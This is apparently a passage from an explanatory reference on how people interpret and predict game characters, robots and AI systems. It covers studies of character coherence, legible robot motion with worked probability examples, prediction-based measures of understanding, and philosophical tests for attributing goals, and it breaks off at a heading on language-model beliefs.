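*SimCity* (1989), Will Wright's game about running a city, starts by relying on players' expectations, much as *Eliza* does, in this case their rough idea of how cities work. Wright, quoted in *EP 8.1* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008), says this first model may be wrong, but it has to get players started on learning the right one. If a shopping district stays empty, the player can check maps of pollution, crime and traffic for possible causes, then build another road and see whether shops move in. Players who ignore traffic jams get a message in the status bar and later a more insistent one. Because the things on the screen correspond to things in the program, each experiment brings the player's idea of the city closer to the real rules. Wardrip-Fruin calls this the SimCity effect.

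A legible agent should aim for the SimCity effect, because people then get better at predicting the agent the longer they deal with it. The effect doesn't guarantee a believable character, though. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 1.6*, says the same approach underlies *The Sims*, whose characters players find easy to understand but not always convincing. The effect also requires time and repeated experiments. A player can keep trying new roads in a city but has few chances to test a theory about a soldier who lives for twelve seconds.

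### Soldiers who surrender

The faults in *Far Cry* and *BlackSite* were accidents, but in *Breaking players' expectations*, Poivet, Pelachaud and Auvray (2025) deliberately created mismatches between characters' appearance and behaviour to measure their effect. They call a character coherent if its behaviour suits its appearance. In a military shooter, soldiers who attack and civilians who surrender are coherent, while soldiers who surrender and civilians who attack are not.

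In the first experiment, 102 players, 91 of them men, watched four short silent videos, one for each combination. The characters came from Ubisoft's *Ghost Recon Breakpoint*. After each video, they rated the character on five scales for intelligence and eight for believability.

Players rated incoherent characters lower on all five intelligence scales. The difference was clearest on the scale from "foolish" to "sensible", where coherence accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Players also found these characters less aware, less understandable and much less predictable. The last result is true almost by definition, since players are unlikely to call a soldier predictable when he does the opposite of what soldiers usually do in such games.

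Whether a character attacked or surrendered seems to have affected competence ratings more than coherence did. The attackers in the videos were the coherent soldier and the incoherent civilian, so the statistical interaction between appearance and coherence compares attackers with characters who surrendered. That interaction accounted for about 13% of the variation in competence ratings, compared with 2% for coherence. Poivet and colleagues cite earlier work that linked aggressive characters to higher scores of this kind, so the attackers presumably got the higher ratings. That would also fit with *Halo*'s playtests, where players took tough enemies for clever ones.

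In the second experiment, volunteers at Ubisoft's Paris office played two missions before rating the same videos. Each mission had ten characters, and players were told to shoot only those they were confident were enemies. One group met only coherent characters. Another met only incoherent ones, so every civilian attacked and every soldier surrendered. For a third group, soldiers and civilians could each attack or surrender, so players couldn't use appearance to identify enemies.

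The players in the reversed world learned its rule. They became more willing to shoot at civilians, and by the end they were surer of their decisions than players in the mixed world, who rightly became less sure about both soldiers and civilians. Players who met only coherent characters shot enemies from further away than either of the other groups, and the researchers think this shows they decided faster.

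The researchers also measured the size of jumps in players' skin conductance, a sign of arousal. The jumps were larger in the mixed world than in the reversed world (p < 0.001), but the evidence that they were larger than in the coherent world was weaker (p = 0.074). The researchers conclude that the mixed world was more stressful than both. Average heart rate didn't differ between the groups.

When these players rated the videos, they too found incoherent characters less sensible and harder to understand. But they also thought these characters had slightly more personality (p = 0.034) and drew more attention. The effect on personality was tiny, explaining about 1% of the variation, and the first experiment had found no such overall difference. It also depended on what players had learned to expect. Those who had met only coherent characters saw more personality in the incoherent ones, while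 those from the mixed world rated both kinds about the same.

Players can therefore get used to characters who behave oddly, if the behavior is consistent. But consistency alone doesn't make characters believable. *Far Cry*'s mercenaries tread water quite reliably, and a player who has seen them do it can exploit it, but they still don't behave like people.

### What players expect of a rival

In strategy games, the computer often plays a role that a person could play, such as the ruler of a rival empire. Gomme (2023), in *Player Expectations of Strategy Game AI*, a doctoral thesis, argues that players therefore expect it to behave much as a person would. He collected 219 comments from 37 forum threads about the AI in *Civilization VI* and *Endless Space 2*, and sorted them repeatedly until he had an account of what annoyed people. He found four expectations:

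- The opponent should compete for victory closely enough to create tension.
- It should play by the same rules as the player.
- There should be an understandable reason for what it does.
- Other players should be able to persuade it to do something else.

Gomme defines tension as the excitement of wanting something to happen while an opponent contests it and the result is uncertain. An opponent can ruin this by being too strong or too weak. One player with no defence against aircraft was invading a country that had three fighter planes within range. The player thought the planes might have stopped the invasion, but the computer didn't use them. Players can lose tension even against a fairly strong opponent if they find a weakness so easy to exploit that they have to stop themselves from using it.

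Even an inaccurate explanation may meet the third expectation. In *Endless Space 2*, players who were winning a war complained that the losing side demanded all their money, resources and technologies in return for a truce. Gomme points out that a person could make the same ridiculous demand and explain that they would never surrender to billions of clones of one man, one of the game's peoples. The demand would then be enjoyable fiction. He adds that players don't have to be right about the AI's reasoning, as long as the explanation makes enough sense to stop them wondering. Such an explanation may keep a character believable, but it won't necessarily help players predict the next demand.

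Gomme calls the last expectation "The Deaf Student". In many comments, players say that the AI does one thing when it should do another, and they post this on forums because they can't tell the AI. Some players were especially angry about computer allies that dragged them into wars without giving them a chance to object.

Gomme looked for complaints in threads about AI, so the comments he collected can't show how many players share them. He also says that players may have other expectations that they don't complain about because the AI meets them. He suggests that large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, may make it more practical to let players change an opponent's behaviour in ordinary words.

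### Characters who can talk about anything

A language model also lets a character answer questions that no writer has prepared for. Korkiakoski, Sheikhi and colleagues tested this in a virtual-reality game about a police interrogation (*An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance*, 2025). The player questions a man suspected of stealing a case of beer from a supermarket, and can ask a police partner for advice. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, writes what both characters say. The program turns the player's speech into text, sends it to the model along with the conversation so far, and turns the reply into speech.

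Eighteen people aged 20 to 25 each played for up to 20 minutes in April 2024. The researchers made the suspect guilty for half of the players and innocent for the other half. Afterwards, the players filled in a questionnaire about how believable the characters were, and the researchers converted the answers to a 0 to 10 scale.

| Quality | Average score |
|---|---|
| Social relationships | 8.24 |
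| Behaviour | 8.09 |
| Intelligence | 7.99 |
| Visual properties | 6.48 |
| Awareness | 6.28 |
| Emotion | 6.16 |
| Personality | 5.74 |
| Agency | 5.34 |

The characters scored low for agency because they stayed in one place and did nothing but talk. The researchers are less worried about the scores for emotion and personality. Players said the characters didn't seem warm or enthusiastic, but the suspect was supposed to be nervous and awkward, and the partner to say little. If the researchers are right, the questionnaire partly measured how friendly the characters were.

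The awareness score is hard to interpret. It was 5.44 when the suspect was guilty and 7.11 when he was innocent, but the researchers suspect that players differed in how they understood one question, which asked whether the character was aware of other characters. The partner could hear the whole interrogation, but the suspect couldn't hear the partner, so the answer depended on which character the player had in mind. With about nine people in each group, a few such misunderstandings could change the scores a lot.

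The suspect spoke fluently, but his guilt wasn't easy to judge. Ten players judged it correctly, six got it wrong and two weren't sure. That isn't necessarily a fault in this game, because the researchers had designed him to keep players guessing. His replies also took almost seven seconds on average, and one took 24. *Halo*'s playtesters had thought a much shorter pause was a bug, but these players agreed only slightly that the delays harmed realism (3.33 out of 5), perhaps because it seems less strange for a suspect to take his time before answering.

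Korkiakoski and colleagues didn't compare their characters with scripted ones, so their study can't show whether the language model made the characters more believable. It does show that such a character can miss what the player does. The program sends the model only words, so if the player lit one of the cigarettes in front of them, the suspect couldn't notice unless the player mentioned it.

Fluent speech can probably raise expectations that a character won't meet. In a reply to Wardrip-Fruin's post on *SimCity*, Dennis Jerz points out that buttons and icons show people what they can do, while a program that accepts free typing doesn't. A character who can discuss anything may seem able to do anything it discusses. Suppose a companion in a shooter agrees to guard a door, but the game has no action for guarding doors. The player turns away, and an enemy walks in. A modern language model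 can converse convincingly for much longer than *Eliza* did, so players may first notice a problem when they act on what it has said.

But a character's speech can have very little to do with the state of the game without disappointing players, as the grumbling mercenaries in *Far Cry* and the *F.E.A.R.* soldier's call for reinforcements show. In the interrogation game, too, players gave high scores for intelligence and social relationships to characters who could only talk. Characters in an interrogation have little else to do, so the study couldn't test what happens when a fluent character fails to keep its word. The partner's advice came closest to something players could rely on, and they rated its helpfulness 4.28 out of 5. The advice was also based on events in the game, because the partner had access to the full record of the interrogation.

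## How can legible behaviour be defined and measured?

Robotics researchers have defined legibility in a way that lets them measure directly whether a person can tell what a robot is about to do. A player's opinion of a game character doesn't show this. Roboticists need the measure because a person who clears a table with a robot has to know which cup its hand is heading for before it gets there.

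Dragan and colleagues defined legibility and predictability as separate properties in a 2013 paper. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) give a fuller account in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. Predictable motion suits an observer who already knows the goal, while legible motion helps one who is still working it out. They compare the difference to handwriting, since people scrawl in a diary but make an effort to write clearly for somebody else.

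### Inferring a goal from part of a path

The account assumes that people expect a robot to reach its goal efficiently, much as Dennett's intentional stance assumes a rational agent. Inefficiency is a cost, C, which might simply be the length of the path. The cheapest path is the most predictable, and predictability falls exponentially as the cost rises:

Predictability = exp(−C(path))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

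Legibility requires working backwards from the path to the goal. After seeing part of a path, the observer gives each possible goal G this probability:

P(G | path so far) = P(G) × exp(V(S,G) − C(path so far) − V(Q,G)) ÷ Z

- P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved.
- S is the starting point, and Q is where the robot is now.
- C(path so far) is the cost of the movement up to Q.
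- V(S,G) is the cost of the cheapest route from the start to G, and V(Q,G) is the cost of the cheapest route from Q to G.
- Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The expression inside exp compares the least effort needed to reach G with the least total effort of a trip to G that begins the way this one has. If the robot has wasted no effort on its way to G, the expression equals zero. The bigger the detour the path would be for someone going to G, the further the expression falls below zero and the less likely G becomes.

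The legibility of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal over time, with early moments counting for more:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Both integrals run from the start of the movement to its end at time T. The weight f(t) can be T − t, which is largest at the start and shrinks to zero at the end.

### One step sideways

Suppose a robot starts at (0,0). Its true goal, B, is at (3,4), and another possible goal, A, is at (−3,4). The cost of a path is its length. Both goals are 5 units from the start, and the observer initially thinks they are equally likely.

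If the robot moves one unit straight towards B, it reaches (0.6, 0.8). It is now 4 units from B, so a trip to B would still total 5, and B gets exp(0) = 1. It is 4.82 units from A, so a trip to A would total 5.82, which is 0.82 more than necessary. A gets exp(−0.82) = 0.44. The probability of B is 1 ÷ 1.44, or about 0.69.

If the robot moves one unit sideways to (1,0), it is 4.47 units from B and 5.66 from A. The detour adds 0.47 units to the trip to B and 1.66 to the trip to A. The weights are exp(−0.47) = 0.62 for B and exp(−1.66) = 0.19 for A, so the probability that the robot is going to B is about 0.77. A robot going to B has therefore made its goal clearer by travelling 0.47 units further than it had to.

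The next table follows both robots, with the second one heading straight for B after its sideways step.

| Distance travelled | Probability of B, straight path | Probability of B, sideways first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The detour helps only at the beginning. By the third unit the straight path is slightly ahead, because the robot on it is closer to B. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four rows, the straight path has a legibility of 0.83 and the bent one 0.86. The bent path's predictability is only 62% of the straight path's.

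These numbers depend on the unit of distance. If we measured the same map in units a tenth as long, the formula would make the observer more than 99.9% sure of B after a fifth of the straight path. Anyone using the formula therefore has to choose a scale that makes its probabilities match how sure real people are.

### Exaggeration and its limits

When Dragan and Srinivasa had a program search for a robot's most legible path, the resulting path bent away from the rival goal. Animators call this exaggeration, one of the principles in Thomas and Johnston's book. Here it followed from the mathematics, without anyone programming it in. Telegraphing an attack in a game works similarly. An ogre first raises its club away from the player, which delays the blow but shows which attack is coming while the player can still react.

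The right amount of exaggeration depends on the surroundings. The program exaggerates more when the possible goals are close together. But if three goals are in a row and the robot is heading for the middle one, the straight path is the most legible, because a curve to either side would suggest one of the other goals. The program may also steer the robot closer to an obstacle than people expect if that makes the goal clearer.

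However, the formula sets no limit on how far the robot can stray from a direct path. In the example above, a robot that went 100 units sideways would leave the observer more than 99% sure that it was heading for B, since A would be even further away. A real person would conclude that the robot was broken or going somewhere else. The formula can't represent this because it assigns probabilities only to the goals on its list.

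Dragan and Srinivasa therefore put an upper limit on a path's cost. To find a good limit, they showed 297 people videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals, with different amounts of exaggeration. People stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and scored higher for a correct answer the earlier they gave it. Scores rose as the limit increased to 40, in the researchers' units of cost, but not beyond that. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. With a limit of 320 rather than 40, they were less confident about the goal and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither.

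### How well the account fits real people

The main experiment, with 432 people, compared predictable and legible paths for a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human. Each character reached for one of two neighbouring objects.

Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated how well it matched. The direct path matched better by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but not for HERB. Five more people were asked how they expected HERB to move, and each gave a different answer. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought HERB would push against that object for support. The account requires a measure of what people think is efficient, and they didn't agree on one.

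The other participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. The legible path scored 6.75 on average and the predictable one 5.73, where random guessing would score about 2.5. The type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, so bending the path helped only a little. It helped least with the human. People guessed his goal accurately but took longer to answer, perhaps because even slightly odd human movement makes viewers less confident.

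Legible movement also seems to help when people work with a robot instead of watching videos. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance on a shared physical task, made the work more fluent and increased trust.

### Robots that seem to think first

A robot that keeps still while it plans can look switched off. *Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) reports that even robotics researchers have made this mistake and narrowly avoided being hit by a moving arm. Dooley, an animator at Pixar, made short films of a robot doing four tasks: opening a door, delivering a drink, showing someone into a room and asking for help plugging itself in. In one version the robot simply acted, while in the other it showed forethought, for example by looking around the door handle and scratching its head before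 reaching for the handle.

The 273 viewers each saw one version of every task, wrote down what they thought the robot was trying to do, and rated how sure they were. Viewers who saw the robot show forethought were surer of their answers (5.69 out of 7, against 5.20 for those who did not). They also found the robot more appealing and approachable, but their descriptions were not reliably more accurate (p = 0.37).

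The task made a much bigger difference. About 84% of descriptions were correct for opening the door, but only 29% for showing someone into a room. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because it counted an answer as correct only if it contained one of two keywords. For the last task these were "direct" and "greet", so an answer that the robot was "showing her in" would have been marked wrong. But the scoring was the same with and without forethought, so it doesn't explain why forethought increased confidence without a clear gain in accuracy. The films may have been too easy to read for forethought to help much, since a robot in front of a door is probably about to open it.

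Takayama and colleagues also didn't measure how early people understood the robot, which forethought should improve most. They recommend that future studies show viewers each film only once and record how quickly they interpret it.

Viewers also rated the robot smarter when it looked pleased after succeeding or disappointed after failing than when it didn't react (4.72 against 3.86). A robot that slumps after dropping a drink shows that it can detect a failure, but the reaction doesn't make it better at carrying drinks.

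### Legible plans and learning agents

Many actions don't trace a path through space, but an observer can still infer a goal from them. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, apply this idea to planners that use a descendant of STRIPS, the scheme behind the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* For each possible goal, they divide the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes every action the observer has seen. Suppose the best plan for making tea takes eight actions, and the best one that includes the robot's actions so far takes ten, giving a ratio of 0.8. A goal that fits those actions perfectly would have a ratio of 1, so the observer should think it more likely than making tea.

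In their tests, more legible plans were usually less efficient, and some planning problems left little room for improvement. The planner also has to evaluate a plan based on what the observer believes about the robot. If a person doesn't know that a robot can open locked doors, seeing it walk towards one won't tell them that it plans to go through.

*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) trained agents to be legible by rewarding actions that were much more likely under their true objective than under the alternatives. In one test, a leader and a follower had to work together to pick up each of six pieces of food on a grid. Only the leader knew the order, so the follower had to infer the next target from the leader's movements. Teams with a legible leader finished at least as quickly as teams with an ordinary one. The follower was a program that inferred goals by probability,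 much as the leader's training assumed. People may not reason this way, as the answers about HERB suggest.

Other researchers have changed what the robot reveals, or to whom. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with robots that help the person controlling them. Such a robot has no goal of its own, so its movement shows what it has inferred about the person's goal, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is. This resembles the meter that fills above a guard in a stealth game, which also shows a degree of certainty. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes planning for several observers at once, since a movement that is clear to one may be unclear to another.

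### Questionnaires and passing for human

Game researchers more often use questionnaires. The believability scale that Poivet and colleagues used in their study of surrendering soldiers includes the statements "It is easy to understand what X is thinking about", "X's behavior is predictable" and "X's behavior is coherent", where X is the character's name. A player who confidently misunderstands a character could agree with all three, because they don't measure whether the player is right.

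Another approach is to test whether people mistake a program for a human player. In BotPrize, a competition that began in 2008, judges played the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004* against both people and programs and tried to tell them apart. Two programs passed in 2012, when judges took them for human more often than they took the real people for human. One of them, MirrorBot, worked partly by copying its opponent's movements. Copying may make a program look human, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the program will do next.

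*The Challenge of Believability in Video Games* (Tencé, Buche and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes a character that seems alive from one that seems to be controlled by a person. Believability contests test for the second. The paper discusses several choices that can change the results. Judges who play the game can test a character's reactions, while spectators may notice more detail. Including real people gives the programs a fair comparison, since people don't usually get perfect scores either. The judges' culture and gaming experience may also affect the results.

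Tencé and colleagues call predictability a classic flaw, because a character that keeps doing the same thing soon looks artificial. The questionnaire, however, includes predictability as a part of believability. Adding random variation to an enemy could therefore help it pass for human but lower its score on the questionnaire. It could also make the enemy harder to fight for players who need to anticipate its actions.

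### Asking people to predict

The most direct test is to ask people what will happen next and check their answers. Two recent experiments did this with simple AI classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, and compared the results with what people said about their own understanding.

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) showed 200 people how a program had labelled sentences about restaurants as positive or negative. The program's labels followed some odd patterns, such as marking "Wasn't good..." as positive. The participants then predicted its labels for new sentences and rated how far they agreed with six statements, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

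The ratings had almost no correlation with the number of correct predictions (r = 0.05). When the researchers made the program partly random, people predicted it less well but rated it just as predictable. People rated it more predictable when coloured highlighting showed which words mattered than when a bar chart gave the same information, but they predicted it no better. However, in a statistical model that accounted for trust and other factors, higher ratings were associated with moderately better predictions, and higher trust with worse ones.

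Schuff and colleagues suspect that people fell back on their own judgment. Anyone can tell whether a restaurant review is positive, so people can easily feel that they know what the program will say. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) offers some support for this. People expected an AI's choices to resemble their own almost as much as they expected other people's choices to, but they predicted other people's choices much more accurately.

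The second experiment used an unfamiliar task, so people could not rely on what they already knew. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict whether a simulated AI would put a wavy line in class A or class B. Highlighting showed which part of the line the AI had used, but for some groups the researchers deliberately put much of the highlighting in the wrong place. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback, then made predictions for 20 more without it.

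| Share of highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People shown the worst highlighting scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among those shown perfect highlighting, 59% agreed.

Good predictions didn't guarantee understanding either. With perfect highlighting, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, but only 12 of them could name the feature the AI used. Nine named the wrong feature and two said they had found no pattern. Some may have understood the rule but couldn't put it into words. Others may have learned to use the highlighting without learning the rule, and would struggle if the highlighting were removed.

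Ratings and predictions can disagree in games for similar reasons. A player usually rates a character after seeing what it did, when it is easy to find a motive that fits. If the player made no prediction beforehand, a motive that would have predicted the behaviour badly can go unnoticed. Ratings also reflect other impressions. In Takayama and colleagues' study, viewers who were surer of their interpretation tended to find the robot more appealing (r = 0.42).

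### What to measure

Ratings are still the right measure when people's impressions are what matters. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) tried to predict which of two AI partners people would choose to work with. People's ratings of the partners predicted the choice correctly more than 80% of the time, compared with 62% for objective measures. A studio that wants players to like a companion should therefore ask them to rate it.

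| Purpose | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The character should seem alive | Ratings of believability, with questions about its personality and awareness |
| The program should replace a missing human player | Whether judges can tell it from real people |
| People must react to it in time | How early they name its goal, and how often they are right |
| People must anticipate it in new situations | Predictions about situations they haven't seen |
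| People must know when a familiar pattern will change | Predictions about cases where the real rule and a plausible wrong one give different answers |

Prediction tests need a baseline. If a guard investigates nine noises out of ten, a player who always answers "he'll investigate" will be right 90% of the time without understanding anything about him. Designers should therefore compare players' accuracy with the accuracy of always giving that answer, and include plenty of cases where the guard ignores the noise.

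In *Halo*, a designer could pause the game just after an Elite dies and ask players what the Grunts it led will do. Players who say the Grunts will run may only have noticed that Grunts run a lot. The designer could then show a fight in which an ordinary Grunt dies and the Elite survives, and ask again. Only players who have connected the panic with the leader's death have a reason to change their answer.

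## When does talk of beliefs and goals help us predict an AI system, and when does it mislead?

A player who thinks Grunts run because their leader died should expect them to stay when the leader lives. In the same way, we can check any claim about what a character knows or wants by changing one fact, working out what the claim now predicts, and seeing whether the character does it.

*F.E.A.R.* suits this test because Orkin has explained the code behind its soldiers. A player might say four things about them: "he wants to kill me", "he knows the door is blocked", "they are flanking me" and "he called for reinforcements". The analysis of these sentences is original to this reference and based on Orkin's description. Nobody has tried the changes as an experiment.

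### Four sentences about the same soldiers

"He wants to kill me" matches the soldier's KillEnemy goal. In ordinary play, the player can use it to predict that he will shoot. It still helps when he can't shoot, because the planner can have him run up and hit the player instead. The word "me" is less reliable, because the planner holds only one target at a time and separate code chooses it. If that code picked someone else, the soldier, unlike a man with a grudge, would lose all interest in the player.

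"He knows the door is blocked" matches the record of the door in the soldier's memory, and correctly predicts that he will come in another way. If the player quietly steps back from the door while the soldier is running round the building, the soldier should carry on to the window, just as a person would who hadn't seen the player move. But a person who knew the door was blocked would also realise that somebody was standing right behind it, and might shoot through the wood. He would also warn his friends. These further predictions are wrong for the soldier, because nothing in Orkin's description links the record about the door to where the player is standing, or passes it on to the other soldiers. A second soldier would presumably try the same door.

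Moving the cover would test a player's explanation that "they are flanking me". If the only crates in a room stand to the player's left and right, soldiers looking for cover run to them, and the player sees attackers on both sides. If the crates are moved to the middle of the room, straight ahead of the player, these soldiers run to the middle, whereas soldiers trying to flank would still look for a way round.

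In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that the same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who reaches for a book and knocks over a cup of coffee meant to reach for the book but not to spill the coffee. Similarly, the soldier means to reach cover and only happens to flank.

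The explanation "He called for reinforcements" fails two easy tests. If the player kills the last soldier before he can speak, the next group is still there further on. If the player lets him speak and then stays put, the call itself won't bring anyone. Players seldom discover this because they nearly always hear the line and walk on.

All four sentences predict behavior well in ordinary play. "He wants to kill me" works because of the soldier's own code. "They are flanking me" works because a level designer put the crates in the right places, so it stops working when the crates move. A player who sees only ordinary play can't tell which sentences depend on the level's layout.

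### Is successful prediction enough?

On Dennett's view, whether a system is a believer depends only on whether we can successfully predict its behavior by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Bridewell makes a similar practical point about AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Lee couldn't predict its moves from its code, so he could only ask what a rational opponent would do to win. It made no difference to him whether anything inside the program resembled a desire.

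The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known reply in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could converse as well as any person, but Block thinks it has about as much intelligence as a toaster, because the people who wrote the conversations did all the thinking. Nobody could build the machine, since there are too many possible conversations, but Block's argument only requires that it be possible in principle. He uses it to show that two systems can behave alike even if only one of them thinks.

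Inner structure matters for prediction however that dispute is settled. We can never be certain from a system's past behaviour what it will do when conditions change. A squad that wants to flank and a squad that wants cover may behave identically in one room and differently once a crate is moved, but we can tell them apart beforehand by reading the code. Dennett can accept this, because a good attribution should also predict what the soldiers do in the rearranged room. Block's machine is a problem for Dennett because it would pass in every conversation we could try, but no real system is like that.

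Inner structure also matters because people expect a lot from a word like "intention". Bridewell collects several of these expectations from philosophy and psychology. Someone who intends to do something has made a decision and tends to stick to it, can plan other things around it, has the skill to carry it out, and knows that they are doing it. They also look for another way when something blocks them, as in Bridewell's example of a robot that finds a door it can't open. The *F.E.A.R.* soldier meets this last expectation very well. He is worse at sticking to decisions, because he drops a plan whenever another goal becomes more urgent and has no plans for later. Bridewell suggests turning such expectations into test scenarios to find out which parts of "intends" apply to a given system.

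### Weighing a goal against a mechanism

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer watches a system receive inputs and produce outputs, and compares two kinds of description. A "device" description is a rule for which output follows which input. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever serves it best. The observer starts by giving the two kinds even odds, and then applies Bayes' rule:

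P(agent | behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D)

A is the probability that the agent descriptions assigned to the observed behaviour, averaged over the goals on the observer's list. D is the same average for the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The observer considers four goals, one for each balloon. A device rule chooses the next move based on the square directly ahead and the previous move. These two inputs have 24 combinations, and a rule can assign any of four moves to each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules.

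Their formulas can be worked through by hand. Suppose the triangle is already moving right along a corridor and takes ten more steps to the right. Each step is the single best move towards the magenta balloon, and the other balloons are all behind the triangle. The observer doesn't know how often this agent makes mistakes, so the formula averages over every error rate from 0 to 1, which gives ten correct moves a probability of 1/11. Magenta is one of four goals, so A is about 1/44. If the triangle is a device, the observer doesn't know which move its rule prescribes when the way ahead is clear and the last move was to the right. The formula therefore averages over every possible mixture of the four moves, which gives ten steps to the right a probability of 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 87%.

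Now suppose that after five steps the triangle turns up a side passage that leads to the balloon and takes four more steps along it. Every move is still the best one, so A stays at 1/44. But the square ahead looks the same before the turn as at every earlier step, so a rule that only reacts to what is ahead explains the turn badly. D falls to 1/17,640, and the probability that the triangle is an agent rises to 99.8%.

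The next table gives the odds that follow from the researchers' own results.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
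| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the efficient trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so even a wasteful route there was unlikely to be an accident. A fairly simple rule could explain the trip to the magenta balloon. Neither kind of description fits random movement well, and it is classed as a "device" only because that description fits slightly better.

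In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. When the agent description assumed a fixed goal, the device description fit better, because the route was a poor way of reaching any single balloon. The agent description fit much better than the device description once it allowed for occasional changes of goal. So how well "wants" describes the triangle depends on whether we let the word cover goals that change.

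Whether talk of goals helps us predict a system also depends on which goals we consider. When the triangle followed the walls, Orseau and colleagues noted that a simple rule for turning at walls described its behavior better than a desire to avoid them. But the only goals they had included were the four balloons, so they did not test avoiding walls as a goal.

A thermostat is close to the borderline. We can say that it "turns the heating on below 20 degrees" or that it "wants the room to be at 20 degrees", and the two descriptions are about equally short. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that can choose a move without looking ahead, is just as reactive. But a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is a few words long. So a system can be an agent in this sense even if it only reacts to its present situation.

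The method does not identify which goal an agent has, as the *F.E.A.R.* soldiers show. Because the crates are on either side of the player, the goals "reach cover" and "flank the player" predict nearly the same movements. An observer could therefore become almost certain that the soldiers were agents without learning which goal they had.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different results?

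Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it isn't trying to. They also think the method can't work for very simple choices, such as picking left or right, because the behaviour is already so easy to describe that a goal can't shorten the description.

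They instead define an agent as a system that would change how it behaves if its actions affected the world differently. The rock isn't an agent, because it would stay exactly as it is in a wider pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if its customers cared more about cost.

They explain the idea with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it meant to only 75% of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if the mouse goes right and 0.30 if it goes left, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

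A clockwork mouse that always turns right would do the same. To tell them apart, the experimenter can put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time. Going left now gives the 0.70 chance of reaching the cheese, so only the real mouse changes direction. The experimenter could also leave the cheese where it was and make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. The real mouse should then set off to the left, because that usually takes it to the right.

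The test is fair only if the mouse can learn what has changed. If the experimenter secretly moved the cheese for a single trial, even a very hungry mouse would go the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the changed world many times, until it has settled into new habits. Their algorithms use the results of many such experiments to work out which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for.

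By this test, the *F.E.A.R.* soldiers are trying to reach cover, because they move to it wherever it is placed. They aren't trying to flank. The last soldier isn't trying to get help when he shouts, either, since he would shout the same line whether or not anyone came.

The answer can change if we count the people who made a system as part of it. Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler. The thermostat still turns it on whenever the room is cold, so the room gets colder. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. By the same reasoning, "they are flanking me" is false of the soldiers alone but true of the soldiers together with the level designers, who would have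 moved the furniture if it hadn't produced attacks from the side.

Their test gives only a yes or no answer and requires someone to label the parts of the system by hand, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. MacDermott and colleagues propose a score for how much better we can predict a system by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on the goal has an average log probability of −0.50, while random guessing has −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

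A system scores zero for a goal that it can't affect. The soldier's shout would therefore score zero for bringing more enemies, even if more enemies arrived after it every time. But his movements affect whether he ends up beside the player, so "they are flanking me" could get a high score in the room with crates at the sides. Someone would still have to move the crates to find out that this explanation was wrong.

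### Do language models have beliefs?

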